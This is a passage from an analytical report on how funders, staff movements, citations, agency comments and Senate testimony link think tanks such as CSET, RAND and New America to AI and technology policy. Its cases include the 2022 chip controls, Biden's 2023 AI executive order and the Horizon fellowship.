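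The first argument came before a conference in June 2016 at which Senator Elizabeth Warren criticised the power of large companies. New America's chief executive, Anne-Marie Slaughter, was about to meet Google's top lobbyist and asked Lynn why Google had not been warned about the event. She told him to "just THINK" about how he was endangering funding for others and mentioned that New America was trying to expand its relationship with the company. Lynn answered that his team did not normally alert companies to its events, that this one had been publicly announced, and that a co-sponsor had tried to get Google employees to join a panel.

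A year later the European Union fined Google $2.7 billion, and Open Markets published a 150-word statement applauding the decision. Schmidt let Slaughter know he was unhappy. The statement disappeared from New America's website and reappeared a few hours later, according to the Benton Institute's *Google Critic Ousted From New America*, which summarises a New York Times report. Within days Slaughter told Lynn that he and his team would have to leave. They negotiated a separation for two months, until Lynn went to the Times and New America dismissed him.

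Lynn said that Google's reaction to the statement was the reason, and he put this in writing to Slaughter before there was any publicity. Slaughter replied that Google had nothing to do with it and that his behaviour had troubled her and his colleagues for over a year. In a public statement, New America (2017) blamed his "repeated refusal to adhere to New America's standards of openness and institutional collegiality". It also said that Open Markets had been there for more than ten years, so Google already knew its opinions. Schmidt also denied any connection, according to Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law.

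Google and Schmidt kept giving during the ten years that New America employed one of their best-known critics. This is a good argument for Slaughter's side, because it is hard to explain if they expected obedience. But Open Markets had also become more prominent, and a speech by a possible presidential candidate is harder to ignore than a paper about monopolies.

In a later post, quoted in The Register's *A furious think-tank boss, Google, and an academic 'fired'* (2017), Slaughter called the dispute a personnel issue and said she would never censor anything. She had wanted to see the statement before it went out and to warn Schmidt about it, which she described as "a defensible minimum courtesy" to a funder. Researchers who have to warn a donor before criticising them will probably criticise them less often. Even if Slaughter was right about why Lynn had to go, New America had come to judge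 his conduct partly by whether he warned colleagues about work that might upset a funder.

*Has the New America Foundation Lost its Way?* (Cohen, 2018), the most detailed account of the aftermath, includes evidence for both sides. The board hired a consultant, who interviewed nearly 40 people connected with New America. Most of the employees he spoke to were confident of its intellectual independence and didn't generally see Lynn's departure as the result of pressure from a funder. But the consultant worked for the board, and anyone still employed there had reasons to be careful. One told him, "We do stifle internal critics: Sometimes we fire them."

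Franklin Foer, then a fellow at New America, told Cohen that the think tank had backed away from a New York event for his book attacking large technology companies. He said it had insisted on a "balanced" panel, which was unusual for a book launch, and that he later heard its head of fundraising had worried about Google's reaction. New America said that people at the meeting remembered it differently, and that it had paid for the writing of the book and promoted it heavily. Phil Longman, who spent 18 years there, said that New America kept its most original thinkers out of donor events because their ideas were "unfundable", and that such people eventually left. Neither man was a neutral witness, since Longman departed with Lynn and Foer joined the board of Lynn's new organisation.

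Google and other companies together provided only 12% of New America's revenue in 2016, up from 5% two years earlier. But New America had no endowment, had moved into expensive offices, and went into 2017 expecting its net assets to fall by $11 million. An institute in that position will worry about losing any large donor.

Open Markets survived as an independent group, apparently with more funding than before, according to Talking Points Memo's *Podcast with Barry Lynn* (2017). Its arguments therefore continued, but no longer under the name of a well-known centrist think tank. New America began publishing the amount and purpose of each gift. It decided against a formal policy on whether staff should warn donors, so researchers there still had to guess whether to do so.

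Lynn's departure from New America is the closest precedent for AI policy, because the donor was a technology company and the dispute was about regulating it. The case shows that a donor's displeasure can influence an institute's decisions without an order or a threat. It doesn't show how often this happens, since similar cases may never become public. The public learned of this one only because Lynn refused to leave quietly, and New America's severance agreements normally included a promise not to disparage the organization.

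The New America precedent also fits corporate donors better than foundations. Google was facing a $2.7 billion fine, and a foundation seldom has a comparable stake in one press release. CSET does have more to lose than New America did, because it has depended on Open Philanthropy far more than New America depended on Google.

### Tobacco, e-cigarettes and climate change

Research on other industries covers more documents than the New America case, but it mostly does not measure changes of opinion. In *Evidentiary Support in Public Comments to the FDA's Center for Tobacco Products*, Hemmerich and colleagues (2017) examined important public comments on flavoured e-cigarettes, and the evidence behind them, from the debate that followed the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2014 proposal to regulate e-cigarettes. Opponents of regulation were more likely than supporters to rely on sources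 that were not peer-reviewed and had conflicts of interest.

These results concern which evidence people chose to cite. A conflicted source might exist because a company paid someone to change their position, or because the company found a researcher who already doubted the case for regulation and paid them to write a report. Commenters could cite the source in either case.

Evans-Reeves, Hatchard and Gilmore (2014), in *‘It will harm business and increase illicit trade’*, looked more closely at where such evidence comes from. In 2012 the British government consulted on selling cigarettes in plain, standardised packs, and four tobacco companies argued that this would hurt the economy and encourage smuggling. The researchers obtained 74 of the 83 items the companies cited for these arguments, traced the financial ties of the people and groups behind them, and could classify 73 of them.

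| | Tied to the industry | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| Items cited | 35 | 38 |
| About tobacco packaging | 32 | 9 |
| Opinion only | 23 | 9 |
| In a peer-reviewed journal | 0 | 2 |

The companies disclosed only three of the 35 ties. British American Tobacco, for example, quoted a shopkeepers' alliance without mentioning that the company helped fund the trade association that financed the alliance.

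The second row of the table matters most for think tanks. Almost everything with industry ties was about packaging, while most of the independent material was about tobacco in general. The industry seems to have paid for work on the question the government was asking. This is good evidence that money can determine which papers get written, but it can't show how much the money changed the writers' views. The sample is also a poor guide to packaging research as a whole, because the companies cited only what helped them.

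Opponents of AI regulation have also asked for more research, in requests similar to those the tobacco industry made about e-cigarettes. *A thematic analysis of tobacco industry responses to the Scottish Government’s consultation* describes how industry groups regularly asked the government to commission further studies of e-cigarettes, which would have delayed any rules.

Evidence about AI is harder to judge by these methods. Researchers had decades of data on what smoking does to people, so a tobacco company that could find no peer-reviewed support was probably wrong. Nobody has comparable data on whether future AI systems will escape human control. Much of the work warning that they might is also not peer-reviewed, and some comes from institutes whose donors share that worry. Hemmerich and colleagues' standards would therefore count against think tanks on both sides.

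Independent experts are also scarcer. Casper and colleagues cite research finding that a large majority of academic computer scientists had at some point worked for a large technology company or taken money from one. If ties were defined as broadly as in the British study, which counted even hospitality, there might be few independent papers left to compare with the industry's.

Climate policy has a similar problem of cause and effect. DeSmog, a website that campaigns against climate denial, reports that the conservative fund DonorsTrust and its sister fund take no position on climate science, but their recipients include some of the groups most active in questioning it. DeSmog describes DonorsTrust as a way for rich conservatives to give to projects that match their ideology, which fits the idea that funders choose groups that already agree with them. One recipient is the Competitive Enterprise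 Institute, which also signed the 2026 letter on AI.

In 2014 the R Street Institute criticised the FDA's tobacco centre and questioned whether it could do its job, in the same consultation that Hemmerich and colleagues later studied. AI companies had no reason to pay for that opinion. An institute that distrusted one regulator over e-cigarettes might well distrust another over chatbots a decade later, whether or not AI companies donated to it.

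## People who move between think tanks, companies and government

The "revolving door" is the movement of staff between government, think tanks and the companies or funders with a stake in policy. Researchers who join a government bring their opinions with them, and they have former colleagues whose advice they trust. This gives think tanks a way to influence policy even if nobody reads their reports.

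An official can carry a frame into policy most directly by drafting rules, because whoever writes the first version largely decides what everyone else argues about. Suppose an official who worries about losing control of AI drafts a rule that makes companies report on their largest models. Other departments may dispute how large a model has to be, but they are unlikely to turn the draft into a rule about software used in hiring. Officials also advise superiors who have time to consider only two or three options, and they choose which outside experts to invite to meetings. Later they may hire people who think as they do, or a company may hire them because it liked their work.

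A list of shared employers can't show that any of this happened. Few people in Washington understand both AI and government, and CSET and RAND employ a good number of them, so almost any administration would hire some of their staff. A politician may also have already wanted a policy and looked for someone who could write it. More convincing evidence would be a draft whose wording appeared in the final rule, a record of a meeting at which an official won an argument, or a change in someone's position after a new appointment.

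### From CSET to the chip controls of October 2022

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department announced rules restricting China's ability to buy advanced computing chips or make its own (*The United States Announces Export Controls*, 2023). Christopher Chivvis and Senkai Hsia describe how the rules came about in a history of Joe Biden's China policy for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2026), a Washington think tank. They interviewed 33 former Biden officials and concede that some of what they heard may have been "self-aggrandizements". They thank Tarun Chhabra and Chris McGuire, two of the officials who did most to design the controls, so their account may give these two a generous share of the credit.

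CSET had been working on proposals for such controls since Donald Trump's first term. Its founding director, Jason Matheny, publicly supported them before he joined the Biden administration. In September 2020 he urged the House Budget Committee to restrict exports of chipmaking equipment together with America's allies.

In 2021 Matheny became deputy assistant to the president for technology and national security. The post was split between the National Security Council (NSC), which coordinates foreign and military policy for the president, and the White House science office. Chhabra, also from CSET, became the NSC's senior director for technology. Saif Khan, who had written several CSET papers on chips, joined the NSC that spring. McGuire came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, where he had been director of research on loan from the State Department.

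Chhabra and McGuire worked with the NSC's economic staff to find the points in the chip supply chain where America could cut China off, and the legal powers to do it. By the summer of 2021 the technology team had set out its approach in an internal strategy paper, which a committee of the government's most senior security officials approved. An initial plan for the first controls was ready by the end of the year.

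The strategy paper is close to the kind of evidence needed, because it connects particular people to a later policy. But it was internal, so outsiders can't compare its wording with what CSET had published.

The controls then took most of another year because other departments objected. Janet Yellen, the treasury secretary, and her deputy thought China would catch up anyway, and that if America stopped selling it chips, it would do so through its own chip industry. They preferred to keep China dependent on American technology. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had similar doubts. Chipmakers also lobbied hard, and one NSC official called Nvidia's efforts a "scorched-earth campaign".

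The Pentagon and the departments of state and energy sided with the NSC, as did Biden in the end. Officials divided roughly by whether their department dealt with security or the economy, as we would expect even if none of them had worked at CSET. The Pentagon already feared that China's armed forces were catching up, and had little need of CSET to raise the concern.

CSET probably made a more specific contribution. Its research and the commission's had found that China would struggle to build its own chipmaking equipment, which gave the NSC an answer to the Treasury's main objection. The alumni also knew the subject well enough to turn a general wish to slow China down into a rule about particular chips and machines.

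Officials also changed the idea once they were in government. The commission had recommended staying at least two generations ahead of China in chips, but the Biden administration decided to make the lead as large as possible. It reasoned that China could combine enough older chips to match the computing power of newer ones.

The public heard a simpler explanation. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, a September 2025 interview, Chhabra recalled that language model development had been a big focus in 2022, but that people found it easiest to understand that computers with these chips could model nuclear explosions or help design weapons. He said this was true, "but not at the scale that would really be impacted by export controls". The policy therefore came partly from a belief about how quickly AI would improve, though much of the public understood it as ordinary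 arms control.

By the time of the interview, Chhabra was head of national security policy at Anthropic, which wants tighter chip controls. He supported them before Anthropic hired him, so the company seems to have chosen somebody who already agreed with it, although critics could see the job as a reward. He now also has a professional reason not to change his mind.

CSET alumni probably made more difference to the timing and design of the controls than to whether America restricted Chinese technology at all. American pressure on Chinese technology companies began before they reached the White House, with the first Trump administration's actions against the telecoms companies ZTE and Huawei. The controls also remained after Biden's staff left in January 2025. The Trump administration loosened them a year later, when it began considering some chip sales to China case by case, but exporters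 still needed licences for those chips. CEPA's *US Chips and China* finds this shift hard to reconcile with the administration's other moves.

### RAND and the 2023 executive order

Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October 2023. Section 4 required companies to tell the government if they were training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was probably more than anyone had used by then. They had to describe the training, how they protected the finished model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the location and computing power of each cluster.

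The order also dealt with privacy, discrimination, job losses and the government's own use of AI, according to the summary in *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* on AGORA, a database of AI laws that a CSET project maintains.

Matheny left the White House in 2022 to run RAND. Jeff Alstott, the RAND scientist who circulated a licensing proposal in April 2023, had worked with him at the White House, according to Politico. Both men were therefore advising an administration they had recently served in.

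In September 2023 Alstott gave a Senate subcommittee six recommendations on AI. Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, complained in a September 2024 letter to Matheny that all six appeared in the executive order. Cruz relied heavily on a December 2023 Politico report, which found that RAND staff had given the White House "substantial" written drafts and had been particularly involved in Section 4 of the order. Politico's evidence included a recording of an internal RAND meeting, according to a machine-written summary, Best of AI's *Think tank tied to tech billionaires played key role*.

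RAND did not deny helping with Biden's executive order on AI. Its spokesman said that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions, and that RAND existed to do research and share it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023). An AI researcher interviewed by Politico objected to RAND making the first recommendations. Liberty Nation, a conservative website, quotes the researcher as saying that RAND had gone beyond "technical assistance" and become an "influence operation", because it had done more than help the administration draft and carry out its own priorities.

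This is one of the best-documented claims that think-tank staff shaped AI policy, since both sides agree that RAND contributed but disagree about how much. The match between Alstott's testimony and the order is weaker evidence than it seems, because ideas about testing and reporting were common in 2023, and several leading companies had promised the White House in July to test their models before release. The administration might have written something similar without RAND. The drafts would be better evidence, especially if they included details that nobody else was proposing, such as a particular threshold.

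Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone who had worked on the order. He also wanted the names of people RAND had since hired from the federal government, and of those whose government work another organisation had funded. These were good questions, though his letter treated safety testing as a step towards censorship. He also wrongly described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of companies including Anthropic and OpenAI.

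The foundation gave RAND another $10.5 million in the month Biden signed the order, again for Matheny to spend as he chose (Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation*). A gift of that size usually takes months to arrange, so the date alone is weak evidence that the gift and the order were connected. RAND also seems to have been most involved in the part of the order closest to the foundation's concerns. Even if RAND wrote most of that part, it added one view of AI risk to an order that already contained several.

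Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

### Investors and company staff under Trump

Trump's second administration recruited most of its senior AI officials from technology companies and the firms that invest in them. The table draws on Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving.

| Official | Post under Trump | Earlier position |
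|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI adviser | Technology investor; former chief operating officer of PayPal |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House AI adviser | General partner at Andreessen Horowitz |
| Michael Kratsios | Director of the White House science office | Managing director at Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI |
| Jacob Helberg | Under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment | Adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, a defence software company |
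| JD Vance | Vice president | Principal at Mithril, a venture capital firm co-founded by Peter Thiel |

Sacks had invested in Palantir, Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's AI company, xAI. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and Palantir, gave $15 million to support Vance's 2022 Senate campaign. Kratsios had also been the government's chief technology officer in Trump's first term, before he moved to a company and then returned to government.

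The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction of data centres, less regulation of AI by the states and more government purchases of AI, especially by the Defense Department. Several of the officials' former businesses stood to gain. Scale AI and Palantir both sell to the department, and Andreessen Horowitz had campaigned against SB 1047, California's AI safety bill.

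Dean Ball, the main staff drafter of the White House's AI Action Plan, had been a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market centre at George Mason University. He joined the White House science office in April 2025, left in August, and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning think tank. Earlier in 2025 he had written *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which argued against a central AI regulator. Because he had published his position, his influence is easier to check, as anyone can compare the paper with the plan. But the administration could also have read the paper and hired Ball because it wanted that kind of plan.

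The timing also makes it hard to credit these officials with the whole policy. Cruz attacked Biden's executive order in a letter two months before Trump won the election, and Republicans had promised to repeal the order in their July 2024 platform. The repeal therefore did not depend on anyone from Andreessen Horowitz joining the White House.

The officials probably had more influence on questions that Republicans had not already settled, such as chip sales to China. Krishnan called the idea of imminent artificial general intelligence "a distraction, harmful and now effectively proven wrong". Someone who believes this has less reason to keep chips from China, because they see no imminent breakthrough that China could reach first. Sacks argued that Chinese AI should run on American chips so that China would have less incentive to make its own, and the administration later allowed more sales.

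Nvidia also wanted this policy, which makes the officials' business ties look worse. But Yellen's Treasury had made almost the same argument about dependence in 2021, and few people would accuse it of working for Silicon Valley. To find out whether Sacks or Krishnan changed the policy, we would need to know what officials were planning before the two men got involved and who changed position afterwards.

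### The Horizon fellowship

CSET's alumni became government employees when they joined the White House, but under the Horizon fellowship, a nonprofit pays people to work inside government. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which Open Philanthropy effectively created in 2022, places experts in AI, biotechnology and other new technologies in congressional offices, federal agencies and Washington think tanks for up to two years. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 allows nonprofits to cover such salaries.

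Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) mentions a community of more than 100 fellows and alumni. Politico counted more than a dozen AI fellows in October 2023, but the newer figure also includes alumni and fellows in other subjects. Grantable's *Horizon Fellowship* lists the pay as $113,000 a year, or $75,000 for junior fellows, plus $15,000 for health care. An office that accepts a fellow therefore gets a specialist without paying the salary.

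Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for the first group. Tax filings show $30.1 million in grants to Horizon from 11 funders between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Good Ventures gave $11.8 million of this, or 39%. The next two largest funders, the National Philanthropic Trust ($7.5 million) and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation ($6.5 million), largely pass on money from individual donors, so the filings don't identify the original source of almost half the total.

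Horizon says it accepts no corporate or government money, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that helps nonprofits find grants. This policy excludes donations from OpenAI or Anthropic, but not necessarily from people who got rich from owning shares in those companies.

In 2023 Horizon had fellows working on AI or biosecurity in the offices of Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators helping Chuck Schumer with AI legislation. Another fellow came straight from OpenAI to work for Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for AI companies. Current or former fellows also worked in the departments of defence, state and homeland security, on two congressional committees, and at RAND and CSET. Matheny sits on Horizon's board, according to Cruz's letter.

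Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that congressional fellows should not work on issues in which their funder has a policy interest, or draft laws or brief legislators on subjects where their funder might gain. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman and former board chair of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows came from. He asked people to imagine a pro-Israel lobby group paying for foreign-policy experts in congressional offices through a foundation that was only nominally separate.

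Horizon's co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not choose which congressional offices fellows joined, and did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks. Open Philanthropy said it had not played an active role in choosing or placing fellows even while it was paying them. But a document it last updated in August 2022 said the programme would consider people "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks". It also said that "ideological diversity" was valued and that fellows were not expected to hold any particular worldview.

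These assurances cover who gets a fellowship and where fellows go, but they don't resolve Stretton's objection, because a fellow whom nobody screened could still help write a bill that the funder cares about. Open Philanthropy's website listed "drafting legislation" among fellows' tasks. The senators' offices replied that fellows worked under senior staff and that senators made their own decisions. Such supervision is a reasonable safeguard if the senior staff know enough about AI to notice what a draft leaves out.

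Congressional offices often lack their own AI experts, which is the best argument for the Horizon fellowship. Zwetsloot said that Congress would ideally have permanent experts of its own, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower it, and hoped programmes like Horizon's would one day be unnecessary. That still seems some way off. *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* (Irwin, 2026) reported in October that no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Moran, a Republican, was about to hire the first. Irwin was writing for Transformer, which shares a funder with Horizon, but other congressional offices could easily contradict the claim if it were wrong.

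Horizon's defenders also point out that other groups pay for fellows. TechCongress placed 15 technologists in congressional offices and committees in 2026 (TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*). But Horizon gave $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, which runs another such programme, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. The practice is clearly normal in Washington, but because of these grants, the two programmes are not entirely separate examples of it.

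There is less evidence about what the fellows changed. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked on the committee's own priorities, including innovation and American competitiveness, which gives little sign that people who fear extinction were setting its agenda. The Senate Commerce Committee's fellow worked mainly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law that subsidises American chipmaking, and the committee then hired the fellow permanently. Helping somebody begin a career in government may well matter more than anything they draft during a fellowship, because they could still be advising legislators in ten years.

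### Counting careers

People who list think-tank alumni in government usually start with a policy and look for connections among those who worked on it, and they nearly always find some. They are less likely to list the Treasury officials who opposed the chip controls or the CSET researchers who never left the university. Politico wrote in 2023 that researchers affiliated with effective altruism "largely dominate" Britain's efforts to regulate advanced AI, but it did not count the people working on those efforts or explain how it decided who was affiliated.

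Affiliation with effective altruism has since become harder to measure, because the label is now politically damaging. Forlini (2026) reports in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* that by September 2026 the Trump administration was attacking effective altruism for promoting AI "doom". Officials have good reason to avoid a label that could lose them a job, and their opponents may benefit from applying it widely. Employment records are more reliable, although they don't show what anyone believes.

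A fairer count would start with government jobs instead of policies. Researchers would list every AI policy job in, say, the White House, the European Commission's AI Office and Britain's technology department over ten years, and record where each holder worked before and afterwards. They would then compare each institute's share of those jobs with its share of the people qualified for them. If CSET employed a fifth of Washington's AI policy researchers and a fifth of the officials had worked there, its alumni would be no more common in government than expected by chance.

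Such a count could show that an institute's staff were unusually likely to get government jobs, but not why. Chhabra's move to Anthropic would look the same in the data whether the company wanted his opinions, his knowledge of chips or his contacts in the Pentagon. To learn what difference he made in either job, researchers would still have to find out what his colleagues were planning before he arrived.

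## How think-tank work reaches legislators

Most think-tank researchers never take a government job, so their work has to reach lawmakers through reports that committees cite, responses to government consultations or testimony at hearings. These routes leave a public record that outsiders can count, unlike a phone call to a former colleague in the White House. Three studies from 2026 counted these records, but none was designed to measure how think tanks describe AI risk. They therefore offer more evidence about whose work reaches legislators than about which dangers legislators hear of.

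### Citations in government documents

Kim, Furnas and Wang (2026), in *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States*, traced who cites whom in about 2 million American policy documents. The documents date from January 1998 to September 2021 and come from 231 think tanks and 105 government bodies, ranging from city councils to Congress.

When a government document cited another policy document, the researchers recorded who had published the cited document and whether it cited any scientific work. They called it "science-based" if it had at least one such citation. That is a low bar, since a long report with one footnote to a journal article would pass, even if its writer had misread the article.

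Government bodies made 48,944 citations to documents without any science in them, mostly documents from other government bodies. They made another 32,219 to science-based documents, most often from think tanks. Think tanks supplied close to 58% of the science-based documents cited in Congress. This supports one assumption behind the complaints about philanthropy, that Congress relies heavily on think tanks to digest research. It doesn't show that officials prefer think tanks to scientists, because the comparison leaves out journal articles that officials cite directly.

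Kim and colleagues also sorted the think tanks into left-leaning, right-leaning and non-ideological. They relied mainly on the positions think tanks had taken on bills in Congress, and otherwise used membership in a conservative network or keywords in mission statements. They then checked whether committees cited different think tanks when control of the chamber changed.

In the House, the odds that a committee document cited a left-leaning think tank were about 50% higher under Democrats than under Republicans. The odds that it cited a right-leaning one were about 20% lower, a difference that was barely statistically significant. In the Senate, the odds of citing a left-leaning think tank were nearly 40% higher under Democrats, but the odds of citing a right-leaning one did not clearly differ. The evidence that committees cite their allies is therefore stronger for the left than for the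 right. The fit of the regressions implies that only about one House committee document in thirty cited a left-leaning think tank.

A committee chair who already wants a bill can ask staff to find support for it, and the staff will look to institutes that agree. Citing a think tank would then be a result of the chair's opinion, not a cause of it. The same selection problem complicates the study of funders.

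Think tanks also cite one another along partisan lines. Left-leaning institutes cited each other about ten times as often as they cited right-leaning ones, while right-leaning institutes cited each other a little more than twice as often as they cited left-leaning ones. There were more left-leaning institutes to cite (72, against 49), but that alone can't explain a tenfold difference. Left-leaning institutes also grew steadily more insular over the two decades. Right-leaning ones showed no clear trend, though they began citing the left slightly more.

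The growth of the database doesn't seem to explain the trend, because leaving out each year's newly added organisations gave nearly the same result. Kim and colleagues point instead to the many new advocacy and single-issue groups on the left. Another possible reason is that right-leaning institutes cite less science, so a left-leaning researcher looking for a well-referenced report would find fewer on the right.

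These findings are hard to apply to AI. The data cover all of public policy and stop 14 months before the release of ChatGPT, so AI can only be a tiny part of them. The division into left and right also fits the dispute over AI badly. The study classifies RAND, CNAS, the Future of Life Institute and Open Philanthropy as non-ideological. It classifies Heritage and R Street as right-leaning, although they took opposite sides on state AI laws. Its list of think tanks includes Open Philanthropy and the consultancy Accenture but not CSET or AI Now.

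In the study, left-leaning and right-leaning institutes both made more use of non-ideological institutes such as RAND when documents drew on science. If this is still true, a donor who wants both parties to hear a particular view of AI risk would do well to fund research at RAND. A researcher could test this by repeating the study on AI documents alone and grouping institutes by main funder instead of politics.

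### Comments to federal agencies

Congress leaves much of the detail of its laws to federal agencies, which usually have to invite public comments before they issue a binding rule. Agencies also ask for comments when they are only gathering views. An institute can use these comments to send its research to the officials who will write the policy.

To study these comments, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register, the government's official journal, and found 208 notices that mentioned AI. They kept 40 that were mainly about AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. These notices drew 13,698 comments, probably including most of those on the AI Action Plan. The researchers then dropped comments shorter than two pages, most of which came from individuals, and near-identical letters from organised campaigns.

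That left 2,664 comments. The researchers checked the language model's extraction of citations against 101 comments they had marked up by hand. The model scored between 0.81 and 0.86 out of 1, which is good enough for comparing large groups but not for judging a single organisation.

More than half of the 26,540 citations were to websites, a category that includes technical reports, news stories and company blogs. Longer comments tend to cite more sources, so the table compares each group with businesses at the same comment length. A figure of 2.0 means the group cited twice as many sources as a business would in a comment of that length.

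| Commenters | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society groups | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |
| Individuals | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

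Universities cited the kind of evidence they produce, while civil society groups cited more evidence of every kind. Trade associations cited more than three times as many legal sources as businesses did. Companies may be leaving citations to the associations that represent them. If so, industry as a whole supports its claims with more sources than a comparison using only businesses suggests.

Because of these figures, Tran and colleagues doubt that comments alone let industry capture regulators. Researchers use the term "information capture" for overwhelming officials with technical material. If companies were doing this through their comments, they should cite more than other groups, especially technical work, but they did the opposite. Still, an official might take a comment from Google seriously because Google sent it, even if it cited nothing.

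The researchers also counted how often organisations cited their own work. Of 779 commenters, 56% did so at least once, but 38 commenters made 55% of the self-citations (2,093 of 3,817). The 38 were 13 civil society groups, ten businesses, nine universities and six trade associations or coalitions. Tran and colleagues do not name them and have no separate category for think tanks. Most think tanks would presumably count as civil society groups, and university centres such as CSET as part of their universities. Some could easily be among the 22 commenters in those two categories, but the published figures don't show whether any are.

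A think tank can legitimately cite its own reports in a comment to an official. Submitting a comment is one of the simplest ways to bring a finished report to an official's attention, and an institute that has studied chip exports for five years will have its own reports to cite. But the official should remember that the comment and the report are not independent, and the same grant may have paid for both.

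Tran and colleagues suggest that the risk of information capture may come from a few organisations that repeatedly introduce their own evidence, rather than from industry as such. If think tanks are among those organisations, the concern would apply to foundation funding as much as to company funding.

However, counting sources doesn't measure how commenters frame AI risk. A comment with 40 references on engineered viruses and another with 40 references on biased hiring software would look the same in this data. To learn which danger each commenter put first, someone would have to read the comments or classify their arguments, as other researchers did with the Action Plan submissions.

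### Witnesses at Senate hearings

Frames are easier to find in hearings, because witnesses explain themselves at length and senators respond. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) studies six AI oversight hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, when Democrats controlled the Senate. The 21 witnesses gave 15 hours of testimony. The table groups them by the job that best explains why they testified.

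| Witnesses | Number | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Technology executives | 8 | From OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, IBM, Nvidia and three smaller AI companies |
| Academics | 6 | Four who study AI or technology policy, a law professor and a journalism professor |
| Media executives and lobbyists | 3 | From Condé Nast and two trade associations |
| Former staff of Google and OpenAI | 2 | Margaret Mitchell and William Saunders |
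| Think-tank researcher | 1 | Helen Toner of CSET |
| State official | 1 | New Hampshire's secretary of state |

Only Toner clearly came from a think tank, and Leach classifies her as an academic who used to work in the technology industry. A generous count would also include David Evan Harris, one of the academics, because he advised a Californian technology policy group. Toner and Harris appeared at the sixth and last hearing, while the executives of OpenAI and IBM had appeared at the first.

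Six hearings of one subcommittee are a small sample, though, and they understate think tanks' access to Congress. Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny of RAND both testified to other committees in 2023.

Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses and senators shared:

- AI will bring enormous benefits, such as cures for cancer or help with climate change.
- Its development is inevitable, so trying to stop or slow it is futile.
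- American AI spreads American values, and heavy regulation would threaten America's lead or resemble China's approach.

The third idea, which Leach calls "AI nationalism", closely resembles the competition frame combined with the regulatory-cost argument. The second idea helps explain why some senators thought a pause was unrealistic. Both ideas also appeared outside industry. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley AI researcher who had signed a public call for a pause, estimated that artificial general intelligence could be worth at least $14 quadrillion.

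According to Leach, senators took up these ideas after hearing them from industry, but in some of the examples the senator spoke first. William Dally of Nvidia told the third hearing that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, an image Senator Cory Booker had used at the first. At the first hearing, Senator Chris Coons also raised the danger of AI that reinforces Chinese Communist values, while the executive who warned against China's style of regulation spoke at the fifth. Lobbyists may have reached the senators before any of the hearings, but the transcripts can't show that.

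Leach coded the testimony alone, so there is no measure of how far another person would have agreed. Leach looked for dominant ideas that reflected faith in technological progress or industry's view of the public interest, which made finding them likely. The study also does not count how often each idea came up compared with, say, calls for regulation. The text gives the number of participants as 16, ten of them from industry, but the study's list has 21 names.

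Some of the conclusions also seem too strong. Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chairman, was proposing licences for AI companies, and Sam Altman of OpenAI supported licensing, yet Leach writes that neither was willing to consider regulation that would slow AI or limit the companies' power. Two of the six hearings were about the future of journalism and election deepfakes, yet the study says the hearings pushed present harms aside. Someone looking for the catastrophic-risk frame would probably have found plenty of it in the second hearing, where Russell and Yoshua Bengio testified alongside Dario Amodei of Anthropic.

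No comparable count by affiliation seems to exist for later hearings, but think tanks have taken part in some of them. *AI Hearings* (2025), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, lists four AI hearings in one week of September 2025. At one of them, a House Judiciary subcommittee debated whether federal law should override state AI laws. Two of the three Republican witnesses came from think tanks, Adam Thierer from R Street and David Bray from the Stimson Center. The third was from the University of Texas, and all three argued that federal law should override state laws. This fits the pattern Kim and colleagues found in citations, where the majority party turns to people who already agree with it.

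Industry was still well represented in 2026. The four witnesses at a House hearing on AI security that June came from Google, a security start-up, the Frontier Model Forum (which leading AI companies set up), and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

A week later, Sarah Myers West of AI Now testified to the Senate Banking Committee about the risks the AI industry poses to the economy and the public, according to AI Now Institute's *AI Now Co-Executive Director Sarah Myers West Testifies Before Senate Banking Committee* (2026). AI Now's small budget evidently did not keep it out of Congress. But the committee chose the hearing's title, which ended with "American Dominance". Witnesses can object to a frame like that, but doing so takes up some of their few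 minutes to speak.

### Being cited and being followed

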